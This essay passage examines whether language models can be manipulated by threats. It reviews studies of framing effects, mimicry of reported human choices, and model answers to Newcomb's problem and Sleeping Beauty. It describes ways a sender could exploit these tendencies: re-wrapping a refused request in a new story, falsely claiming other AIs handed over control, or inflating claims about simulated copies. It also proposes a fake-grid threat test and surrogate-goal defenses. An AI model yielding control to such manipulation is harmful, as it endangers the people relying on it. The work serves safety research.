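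Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, looked for this pattern in 2,550 decisions by GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Each story offered a choice between a certain gain of half a point, a 50% chance of one point, and a 25% chance of two, so all three options had the same expected value. In a second version of each story, the points were losses to prevent.

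In a border dispute, the models chose the middle option, matching the other side's military moves, 75% of the time when they were losing territory and 32% when they could gain it. A story about changing jobs had the opposite effect, with the models choosing the safe option 87% of the time when they faced a loss and 42% when they faced a gain. Payne also tested two models, GPT-4o and o3, with mathematical symbols in place of the stories, and both said every time that the options were equally good.

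The largest effect came from a story about a championship match, but it is weak evidence of irrationality. When the match was tied, the models chose the certain half-point 89% of the time. If half a point wins the match, a maximiser that wants to win should make the same choice, because the other options have only a 50% or 25% chance of success. When the team was 15 points behind, the options could only stop it from falling further behind, and the models chose the riskiest one 86% of the time. A maximiser that cared only about winning would have no reason to prefer one option over another. The border dispute is better evidence, although a country might reasonably care more about keeping territory than about gaining it.

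A sender who was refused could therefore try putting the same numbers in a different story. But the models didn't become reckless in every story. In the three English-language stories about international conflict, they chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions.

A sender could also tell the AI what others had done. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested whether GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy human choices even when they have no good reason to. In one study, the models read that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had the same value, and that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Anyone would prefer the larger sum, so this choice doesn't show which currency people like better. GPT-4o still concluded in every session that people preferred Tenits (or Tanas, when the researchers swapped the names), and both models tended to favour that currency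 themselves.

Another study used a coin toss that won $6 or lost between $2 and $7. Across 800 sessions, the models first read about an invented experiment in which people either avoided losses or sought gains. Qwen gave a loss about 1.74 times the weight of an equal gain after reading that people avoided losses, and about 0.93 times after reading that they sought gains. For GPT-4o the figures were about 1.24 and 1.07. Whether the experiment had 43 or 10,583 participants made almost no difference.

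The models even copied behaviour that was described as a bias in the texts they were given. GPT-4o normally gave losses 1.09 times the weight of gains. This ratio rose to 1.79 after it read the abstract of a review that put the human figure at 1.96, and was 1.04 after it read one that put it at 1.07. The prompt told the models to answer using only the text provided, so they may have been following instructions. The coin-toss study is more convincing because it had no such instruction. But in the currency study, fewer sessions followed people's supposed preference when doing so could halve the expected winnings than when it did not reduce them.

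If newer models behave the same way, a sender could make the threat more likely to work by falsely reporting that most AIs in this position had handed over control. Imitation could also protect a model, since many people who write about Pascal's mugging treat paying the mugger as absurd. But a model that refused for this reason might not recognise the same threat in a message about a power grid.

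### Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty

Policy-based decision theory matters most for credible threats, and Newcomb's problem is the usual test of whether someone reasons that way. You can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she foresaw that you would take it alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already in them. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the closed box if the predictor is reliable enough, because people who choose that way usually get the $1,000,000.

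The online post *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports an informal test of Newcomb's problem in early 2026 on three Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max) and four American ones (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4). All seven took only the closed box. The post also reports that Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models, and models that answered questions about decision theory better, were more likely to take only the closed box.

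The post's author then reduced the large prize to $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. Grok still took only the closed box, although, like DeepSeek, it calculated that taking both was worth more. The author took this to mean that Grok was acting on principle. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the closed box earns an average of 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991, while taking both earns $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001, or about $1,010. Functional decision theory therefore also recommends taking both boxes, and DeepSeek followed it more closely than Grok did.

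The models also answered the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty falls asleep and someone tosses a coin. She wakes once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and the second time she doesn't remember the first. All seven models said that when she wakes, the probability that the coin landed heads is one third, which follows from counting the three possible awakenings equally.

The same way of counting could make an AI easier to threaten. Suppose an AI thinks there is a one in a million chance that the sender of a threat is running 10^12 copies of it, and that otherwise it has no copies. If it weights each possibility by the number of copies, as the answer of one third suggests, it will be about 99.9999% sure that it is one of the sender's copies. The sender could raise that figure just by claiming to run more copies. An AI that gave the other common answer, one half, would still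 put the chance at about one in a million.

These answers are weak evidence of how an AI would respond to a threat. The author asked for the models' "personal" answers, didn't repeat the questions systematically, and describes the work as an exploration. Both puzzles are famous, so the models may have learned the answers from discussions online. A model that recommends taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem may not apply the same reasoning to a blackmail letter.

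### Testing a model with threats

None of these experiments involved threatening a model with the deaths of simulated people or with its own shutdown. The models also had nothing real to lose, because they only stated what they would do with imaginary money or territory.

A more direct test could put a model in charge of a realistic but fake electricity grid, where obeying a stranger would apparently kill 1,000 people. The stranger would threaten to kill simulated people if the model refused. Researchers would vary the number threatened while keeping fixed, at 10^-20, the amount by which obeying reduces the probability of those deaths. An AI that counts every death equally would refuse if fewer than 10^23 people were threatened and obey if more were. An AI whose utility is bounded at the equivalent of 10^12 lives would always refuse.

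Credible threats would need a separate test, because refusing them could reflect either good reasoning or habit. In some runs, the model could find out that an intruder had chosen it because he expected it to give in. In others, the threat could come from a faulty machine that threatens everyone, however they respond. An AI with a policy-based decision theory might refuse the intruder but obey the machine if enough lives were at stake. One that had merely learned to refuse threats would refuse both. The model might still suspect that the grid was fake, so researchers would have to check whether this affected its choice.

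Other researchers are trying to make threats against language models less harmful. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) proposes ways to give a model a surrogate goal, such as preventing the platinum sphere in Tobias Baumann's example. The simplest is a prompt that tells the model to adopt the goal and explains the little-known idea behind it. The prompt also includes examples of threats against the surrogate, ordinary threats, and messages that aren't threats.

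These examples are meant to stop the model from mistaking an ordinary offer for either kind of threat. But an extortionist has no reason to threaten the sphere instead of the people if he can't see the prompt, or if he suspects that the AI's operators will delete the prompt once he has made his threat.
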